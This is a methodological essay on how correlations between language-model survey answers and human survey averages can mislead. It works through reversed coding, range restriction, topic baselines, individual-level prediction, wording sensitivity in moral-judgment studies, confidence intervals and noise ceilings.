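| Tax evasion 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
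| Tax evasion 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Tax evasion 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Health care 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Health care 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Health care 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With the original coding, the model reverses the human order of the items within each topic, so the correlation is −1 for tax evasion and −1 for health care. Across all six items, the correlation is 0.95 because people and the model both score tax evasion low and health care high.

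The top of the fraction in Pearson's formula shows how this happens. It splits into a part between topics and a part within them, where m̄ₜ and h̄ₜ are the model and human averages for topic *t*, and nₜ is its number of items:

Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)(hⱼ − h̄) = Σₜ nₜ × (m̄ₜ − m̄)(h̄ₜ − h̄) + Σₜ Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄ₜ)(hⱼ − h̄ₜ), with the last sum over the items in topic *t*

The between-topic part is 6.00 and the within-topic part is −0.16. Their sum, 5.84, divided by 6.16 gives 0.95. This correlation fairly summarizes how well the model distinguishes unpopular practices from popular ones. But readers would probably also expect a model with a correlation of 0.95 to rank forms of tax evasion by how much people mind them, which the figure doesn't show.

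### Reversing a scale on both sides

Subtracting every health care score from 5 reverses the scale for that topic, for both the people and the model. The model's error on each item stays the same size, so its mean absolute error is still 0.27. But the correlation across the six items falls from 0.95 to −0.45. Both topics now have low averages, 1.4 and 1.6, so the between-topic part shrinks to 0.06. The within-topic part is still −0.16, which outweighs the between-topic part and makes the correlation negative.

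Opinion questionnaires often mix statements that liberals tend to agree with and statements that conservatives tend to agree with, so researchers often have to choose which direction to score each item. They should fix a coding rule before seeing the results, such as having a high number always mean agreement with the printed statement, or always mean more of the attitude the questionnaire measures. This prevents them from picking the direction that gives the more flattering result, but it doesn't make the chosen direction right. It also helps to recompute the correlation after reversing randomly chosen items in both the model's and the humans' scores, and to report how much it changes.

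Another option is a coefficient that doesn't depend on the coding. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed one in 1969, which measures deviations from the midpoint of the scale, *c*, instead of from the average item:

r_c = Σⱼ (mⱼ − c)(hⱼ − c) / √[Σⱼ (mⱼ − c)² × Σⱼ (hⱼ − c)²]

Reversing an item changes the sign of both of its deviations, so their product stays the same. In the example, r_c is 0.95 under either coding. It is high because the model is on the same side of the midpoint as people on every item. So r_c doesn't depend on how the items are coded, but it doesn't show that the order within each topic is backwards.

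### Range restriction

The correlation also rises when the items differ more from one another. Suppose each of the model's means equals the human mean plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If s_h is the standard deviation of the human means across items, then

r = s_h / √(s_h² + 0.3²)

The correlation is 0.94 with a varied questionnaire, where s_h is 0.8, but only 0.55 with a narrow one, where s_h is 0.2, although the errors are just as large. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Because of it, correlations from studies with different questionnaires are not comparable, and anyone can raise a correlation by adding a few items that get nearly unanimous answers, some at each end of the scale.

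The simplest remedy is to report the correlation within each topic, along with the number of items. If the topics are too small for that, the researcher can subtract each topic's average from the model's scores and the human scores, then compute one correlation across all items, which gives −1 in the example. It seems best to use the questionnaire's sections as the topics, because a researcher who defines the topics afterwards can pick ones that produce a preferred correlation.

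A topic-mean baseline predicts each item's human mean from the human average of the other items in its topic. It shows how high a correlation can be achieved by knowing only each item's topic. In the example, the baseline beats the model on both correlation (0.97 vs. 0.95) and mean absolute error (0.20 vs. 0.27).

### What averaging over people hides

A model can match a group's average while getting the averages of its subgroups wrong. If young people average 3.2 on the income item, older people average 2.4 and each makes up half the population, the overall mean is 2.8. A model that swaps the two averages also gets an overall mean of 2.8.

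Ahn and colleagues measured how much this matters when a model tries to predict particular people's answers. In their main dataset, GPT-4.1 received each participant's earlier survey records, including personality measures and economic preferences, and predicted that person's answers to new questions. This is the study with the correlation of 0.774 between model and human means across 133 items. They then split every answer into two parts:

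answer = average human answer to the item + the person's deviation from that average

After the item averages were subtracted from both the real answers and the predictions, the remaining deviations had a squared correlation of 4.4% (a correlation of about 0.21) across 108,160 pairs of a person and an item. The predictions also varied too little, with a standard deviation 0.63 times the human one for a typical item.

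The 4.4% that GPT-4.1 explained came from information about the individuals. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person's predictions to another participant in the same study, the figure never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 shuffles. Shuffling an item's predictions doesn't change their mean, so the correlation between item means is the same for the real pairing and a random one.

They also tested a baseline that predicts the same answer for everyone, the average of other participants' answers to the item. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement, it scored 76.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 75.8. The baseline also scored higher in the other three datasets, by up to 2.9 points. It requires human answers to the same question, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has answered yet. But the result shows that a model can score over 75 on this accuracy measure without distinguishing between people.

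Random answering explains only part of why the model predicted people's deviations poorly. In another of the datasets, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart; 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable, and the model explained 5.3%. Most of the stable part was specific to the question and did not come from some people giving higher answers in general.

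More information about each person helped only a little. In the main dataset, the explained share was 0.1% without a personal description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full records. An ordinary regression on the same records reached 9.0%, but it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question. Training GPT-4.1 on human answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. However, it lowered the item-mean correlation from 0.77 to 0.59 and raised the average error in the item means from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

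### When the group average is enough

None of this counts against an item-mean comparison that isn't meant to describe individuals. As Ahn and colleagues point out, a study that estimates a population average doesn't need to reconstruct each person. A study of what a model tends to say has no individuals to match. A pollster needs the averages in the right order to find the least popular of fifty proposals, and also needs the right levels to find out how popular they are.

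Averages don't show who holds an opinion, how opinions go together, or how an answer changes with age or income. Accurate averages also don't indicate where a model will match individuals well. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small open models answer 42 items from the European Social Survey as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, while a regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21. The main model, Qwen 2.5-7B, did not match individuals better in the countries where it better matched the profile of item averages. The correlation between the two was −0.21, with a 90% interval from −0.49 to 0.10.

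### Countries and topics in one correlation

International studies often treat each combination of a country and a topic as one data point. If we read the six rows of the earlier table as two topics in three countries, the model ranks the countries in reverse order on both topics, yet the correlation is still 0.95.

In Wang's results, Qwen's averages correlated at 0.82 with the human ones across all 1,260 combinations of country and item, but the median was 0.44 when Wang calculated the correlation across the 30 countries separately for each item. The higher figure partly reflects differences between items, including the lengths of their scales, which Wang had not converted to a common range for this calculation. Calculating one correlation per country doesn't remove these differences, because it still compares items. Those correlations ran from 0.69 to 0.91, a range too narrow to show which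 countries the model represents well.

For 11 of the 42 items, the correlation across countries was negative, and 10 of these were among the 13 items whose numbers ran against the direction of the question. Most prompts gave only a range such as "0-10", so Qwen seems to have captured the differences between countries but applied the scale in the wrong direction. On a smaller set of items, Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words. Before this change, naming the respondent's country made the ranking worse on items with reversed numbers. Afterwards, it improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such items.

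The best-known correlations of this kind concern moral judgments. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, gave models pairs of statements such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never justifiable". They subtracted the log-probability of the last token in the negative statement from that of the last token in the positive one, then averaged the result over five pairs of wordings. Taken literally, this formula is flawed for the pair above because both statements end in "justifiable". It compares how likely that word is after "always" and after "never", but leaves out how likely "always" and "never" are themselves.

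Ramezani and Xu correlated the models' scores with average answers in the World Values Survey, over 1,028 combinations of 55 countries and 19 topics, and in a Pew survey with 312 combinations. GPT-3's log-probability scores had a correlation of 0.41 on the World Values Survey and 0.50 on Pew. These correlations depend on how well a model distinguishes topics as well as countries, so a model can get a positive correlation just by rating theft as worse than divorce everywhere. Scoring each topic without a country name, as they also did, gives a useful baseline because the score is the same for every country. Any correlation between these scores and the 1,028 survey averages comes only from differences between topics.

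Another of their experiments indicates how much the topics matter. They trained GPT-2 on part of the World Values Survey and tested it on the rest. The correlation was 0.83 when they left out random combinations of country and topic, 0.76 when they left out whole countries, and only 0.51 when they left out whole topics. A random split lets the model learn how people in other countries judge the same topic, which explains much of the 0.83.

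To isolate country differences, Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, standardised the survey scores and GPT-4's scores across countries within each of 18 moral issues. This removes the differences between issues. It also makes the coding direction irrelevant, because reversing an issue changes the sign of both standardised scores. GPT-4's scores were its answers when asked to estimate each country's average, not log-probabilities. The overall correlation was 0.47, but correlations for individual issues ranged from 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport to 0.90 for homosexuality.

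The issues fell into two groups. When Strimling and colleagues averaged each country's scores within a group, the correlation between GPT-4's estimates and the surveys was 0.85 for personal and sexual issues and 0.23 for violence and dishonesty. GPT-4 appeared to place countries on a single line from conservative to liberal. The correlation between its country averages for the two groups was −0.86, compared with 0.14 in the surveys. In low-income countries, its estimates for violence and dishonesty had a correlation of −0.16 with the surveys, although the paper's abstract omits the minus sign.

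Range restriction may explain part of the contrast between the groups, because countries differ much less on theft than on sex. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi et al.) reports that national averages had a variance of 0.219 for sex before marriage and 0.015 for stealing property, on a scale from −1 to 1. The small models' answers varied much less across countries than the survey answers did, with an average variance between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey. Wang's results also fit range restriction, as Qwen ranked countries better on items where the real differences were larger (a correlation of 0.46 among items without reversed numbers).

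### Signs that change with the word pair

In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) repeated the moral-judgment method with small models and reported each pair of wordings separately. Their two templates start with "In [country]" and "People in [country] believe". The table gives the correlations with the World Values Survey for the smallest GPT-2 and for BLOOMZ-560M, the model that did best overall.

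| Wording | GPT-2, "In" | GPT-2, "People" | BLOOMZ, "In" | BLOOMZ, "People" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always / never justifiable | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| right / wrong | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| morally good / morally bad | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| ethically right / ethically wrong | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ethical / unethical | −0.11 | −0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

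A researcher who chose "always justifiable" would conclude that GPT-2's moral judgments are the opposite of the public's, while one who chose "ethically right" would find a weak match. Both results are significant at the 0.1% level. The scores from the five pairs disagree with each other, so their average of 0.04 doesn't show that GPT-2 knows nothing about public morality. The "always justifiable" pair gave the worst result even though it is the closest to the survey question, which asks what is justifiable.

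Even the averages are hard to reproduce. For GPT-2 Large, the World Values Survey and the same five pairs, Ramezani and Xu reported a correlation of 0.21, while Papadopoulou and colleagues found −0.03 with the "In" template. A larger follow-up with about 20 models, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), found 0.01. Differences in templates and data processing presumably explain this, but it isn't clear which differences matter.

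Among the models the follow-up scored by log-probability, correlations with the World Values Survey ranged from −0.41 for a small Qwen model to 0.44 for Gemma-9. GPT-4o reached 0.50, but its log-probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers asked it for a number instead, and they advise against comparing the two kinds of score directly. These models are all obsolete, but the sensitivity to wording comes partly from the measure, so anyone who uses it on a current model should report the correlation for every pair.

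### How uncertain the correlation is

With few items, even a large correlation is uncertain. The usual confidence interval first converts *r* to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly constant:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.60 on 20 items, *z* is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.243. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.82. About 160 items would narrow the interval to between 0.49 and 0.69.

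This formula assumes that the item means are roughly normally distributed, but bootstrapping does not. The researcher draws *n* items at random from the *n* items, allowing repeats, keeps each item's human and model means together, and recomputes the correlation. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same draws for both and look at the distribution of the difference between their correlations, because an item that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

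Both methods treat the items as independent draws from a larger pool of possible questions. But real questionnaires contain batteries of near-identical items, such as trust in the police, the courts and parliament. If the 20 items were ten pairs of near-duplicates, the interval would be closer to the ten-item interval of −0.05 to 0.89. Resampling whole topics instead of single items corrects for this. With only two or three topics, though, no resampling scheme can provide much information about how the result would carry over to other topics.

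Country-topic pairs are an extreme case. If all 1,028 pairs were independent, GPT-3's correlation of 0.41 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.46. If only the 19 topics counted as independent, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.73. The correct width is probably somewhere in between, but the significance levels in the moral-judgment studies all treat every pair as independent. This is how Papadopoulou and colleagues could get highly significant correlations of opposite signs from one model.

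Some recent studies account for such dependence. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) resamples whole topics, uses the same draw for every model and language, and assigns the same results to countries that share a language. It also repeats the analysis leaving out one topic at a time. *The Culture Within* (2026) tests whether countries that a model represents as similar also have similar survey answers. Its 43 countries form 903 pairs, but each country appears in 42 of them. The study therefore shuffles the country names 2,000 times to estimate the correlation expected by chance, and checks that geography alone does not explain the match.

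Splitting the data by topic also raises the risk of a false positive. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 43%. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether the position a model treats as politically neutral in each language follows the survey answers of that language's speakers on 11 topics. It found no reliable relationship for any topic after correcting for multiple tests.

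None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the researcher's own choices. Ramezani and Xu tested whether models can identify which of the 19 topics divide countries most, and found a correlation of 0.73 for GPT-2 Medium. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* reports −0.20 for the same model and survey. The topics are identical, so the difference must come from the procedure. The second study's best result was 0.62, for GPT-2 Large on eight Pew topics, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.92.

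### Sixteen synthetic countries

The work of Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues shows how little one can conclude from sixteen data points. They wanted to give a model a country's preferences without naming the country. They started with the Global Preferences Survey, which measures six traits, including trust, patience and altruism. For each country, they recorded only whether each trait was above or below zero on the survey's scale, then trained a small add-on for Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers that fit this pattern. The sixteen countries had only thirteen different patterns, so some add-ons learned from identical labels.

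The test averaged the add-ons' mean scores on nine World Values Survey items about trust. The add-ons ranked the countries much as the Global Preferences Survey does (rank correlation 0.74, interval 0.44 to 0.88), so the training had worked. But their rank correlation with people's answers to the same nine items was 0.32, and the interval, −0.22 to 0.77, is wide enough to include both a strong match and a weak negative relationship.

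The human answers to these items had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the Global Preferences Survey. The two surveys may therefore measure somewhat different kinds of trust, and a weak match wouldn't necessarily mean that the model did poorly. For this reason, Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the model agrees with people. They computed their intervals by resampling countries, and they note that this leaves out sampling error among respondents, measurement error in the Global Preferences Survey and the variation that retraining would produce.

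The study also found that the best set-up depended on the measure. The trained add-ons with a neutral prompt had the highest rank correlation with the Global Preferences Survey, 0.74, but their answer shares were the furthest from the human ones, with an average total variation distance of 0.487. The untrained model with the country's name in the prompt had the smallest distance, 0.369, but a rank correlation of only −0.07. The researchers could not confirm that all the runs used identical software and model files, so the comparison is only descriptive.

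### Noise ceilings and human baselines

Sampling error in the survey limits how high the correlation can go. The reliability of a set of item means is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items:

reliability = variance of the true item means / (variance of the true item means + sampling variance)

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human means × reliability of the model's means)

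Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the true item means have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model's scores contain no noise. With 1,000 respondents, the ceiling on the correlation is practically 1. With 50 respondents, which is common for a small demographic group, it is 0.94. If there are 50 respondents and the items are so similar that their true means have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the ceiling drops to 0.58, so a model with a correlation of 0.55 would be close to the best result that could be expected.

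The true variance is unknown, but researchers can estimate the reliability by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and correlating the item means of one half with those of the other. If this split-half correlation is *q*, the reliability of the full sample is 2q / (1 + q), because the full sample is twice as large as each half. A split-half correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89 and the ceiling of 0.94 mentioned above. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results makes the estimate more stable.

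In Wang's study, the median split-half correlation across countries was 0.98, so survey noise cannot explain why Qwen's median was only 0.44. The model's scores were also noisy, because Wang sampled its written answers at random. An item's correlation typically differed by 0.06 between two identical runs, and Wang did not interpret smaller effects.

Comparing a model's score with a ceiling shows how much it could improve, and comparing it with a simple prediction method shows how much of the score was easy to get. Wang predicted each country's answers by averaging the human answers from its neighbours. These predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 and were closer to the true level than Qwen's on 41 of 42 items. The method requires surveys in neighbouring countries, but where those exist, the model adds little. *Plausible but Not Valid* makes both comparisons for 37 models on a Lithuanian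 workplace survey. The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity, and a statistical method that imitates the answer patterns of other respondents scored 0.82. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89, so the ceiling was below a perfect score.

Other human populations are also a useful baseline. Ramezani and Xu report a correlation of 0.94 between the moral ratings of European and North American countries in the World Values Survey. A model that reproduced the North American averages exactly would therefore have a correlation of 0.94 with Europe, without any information specific to Europeans.
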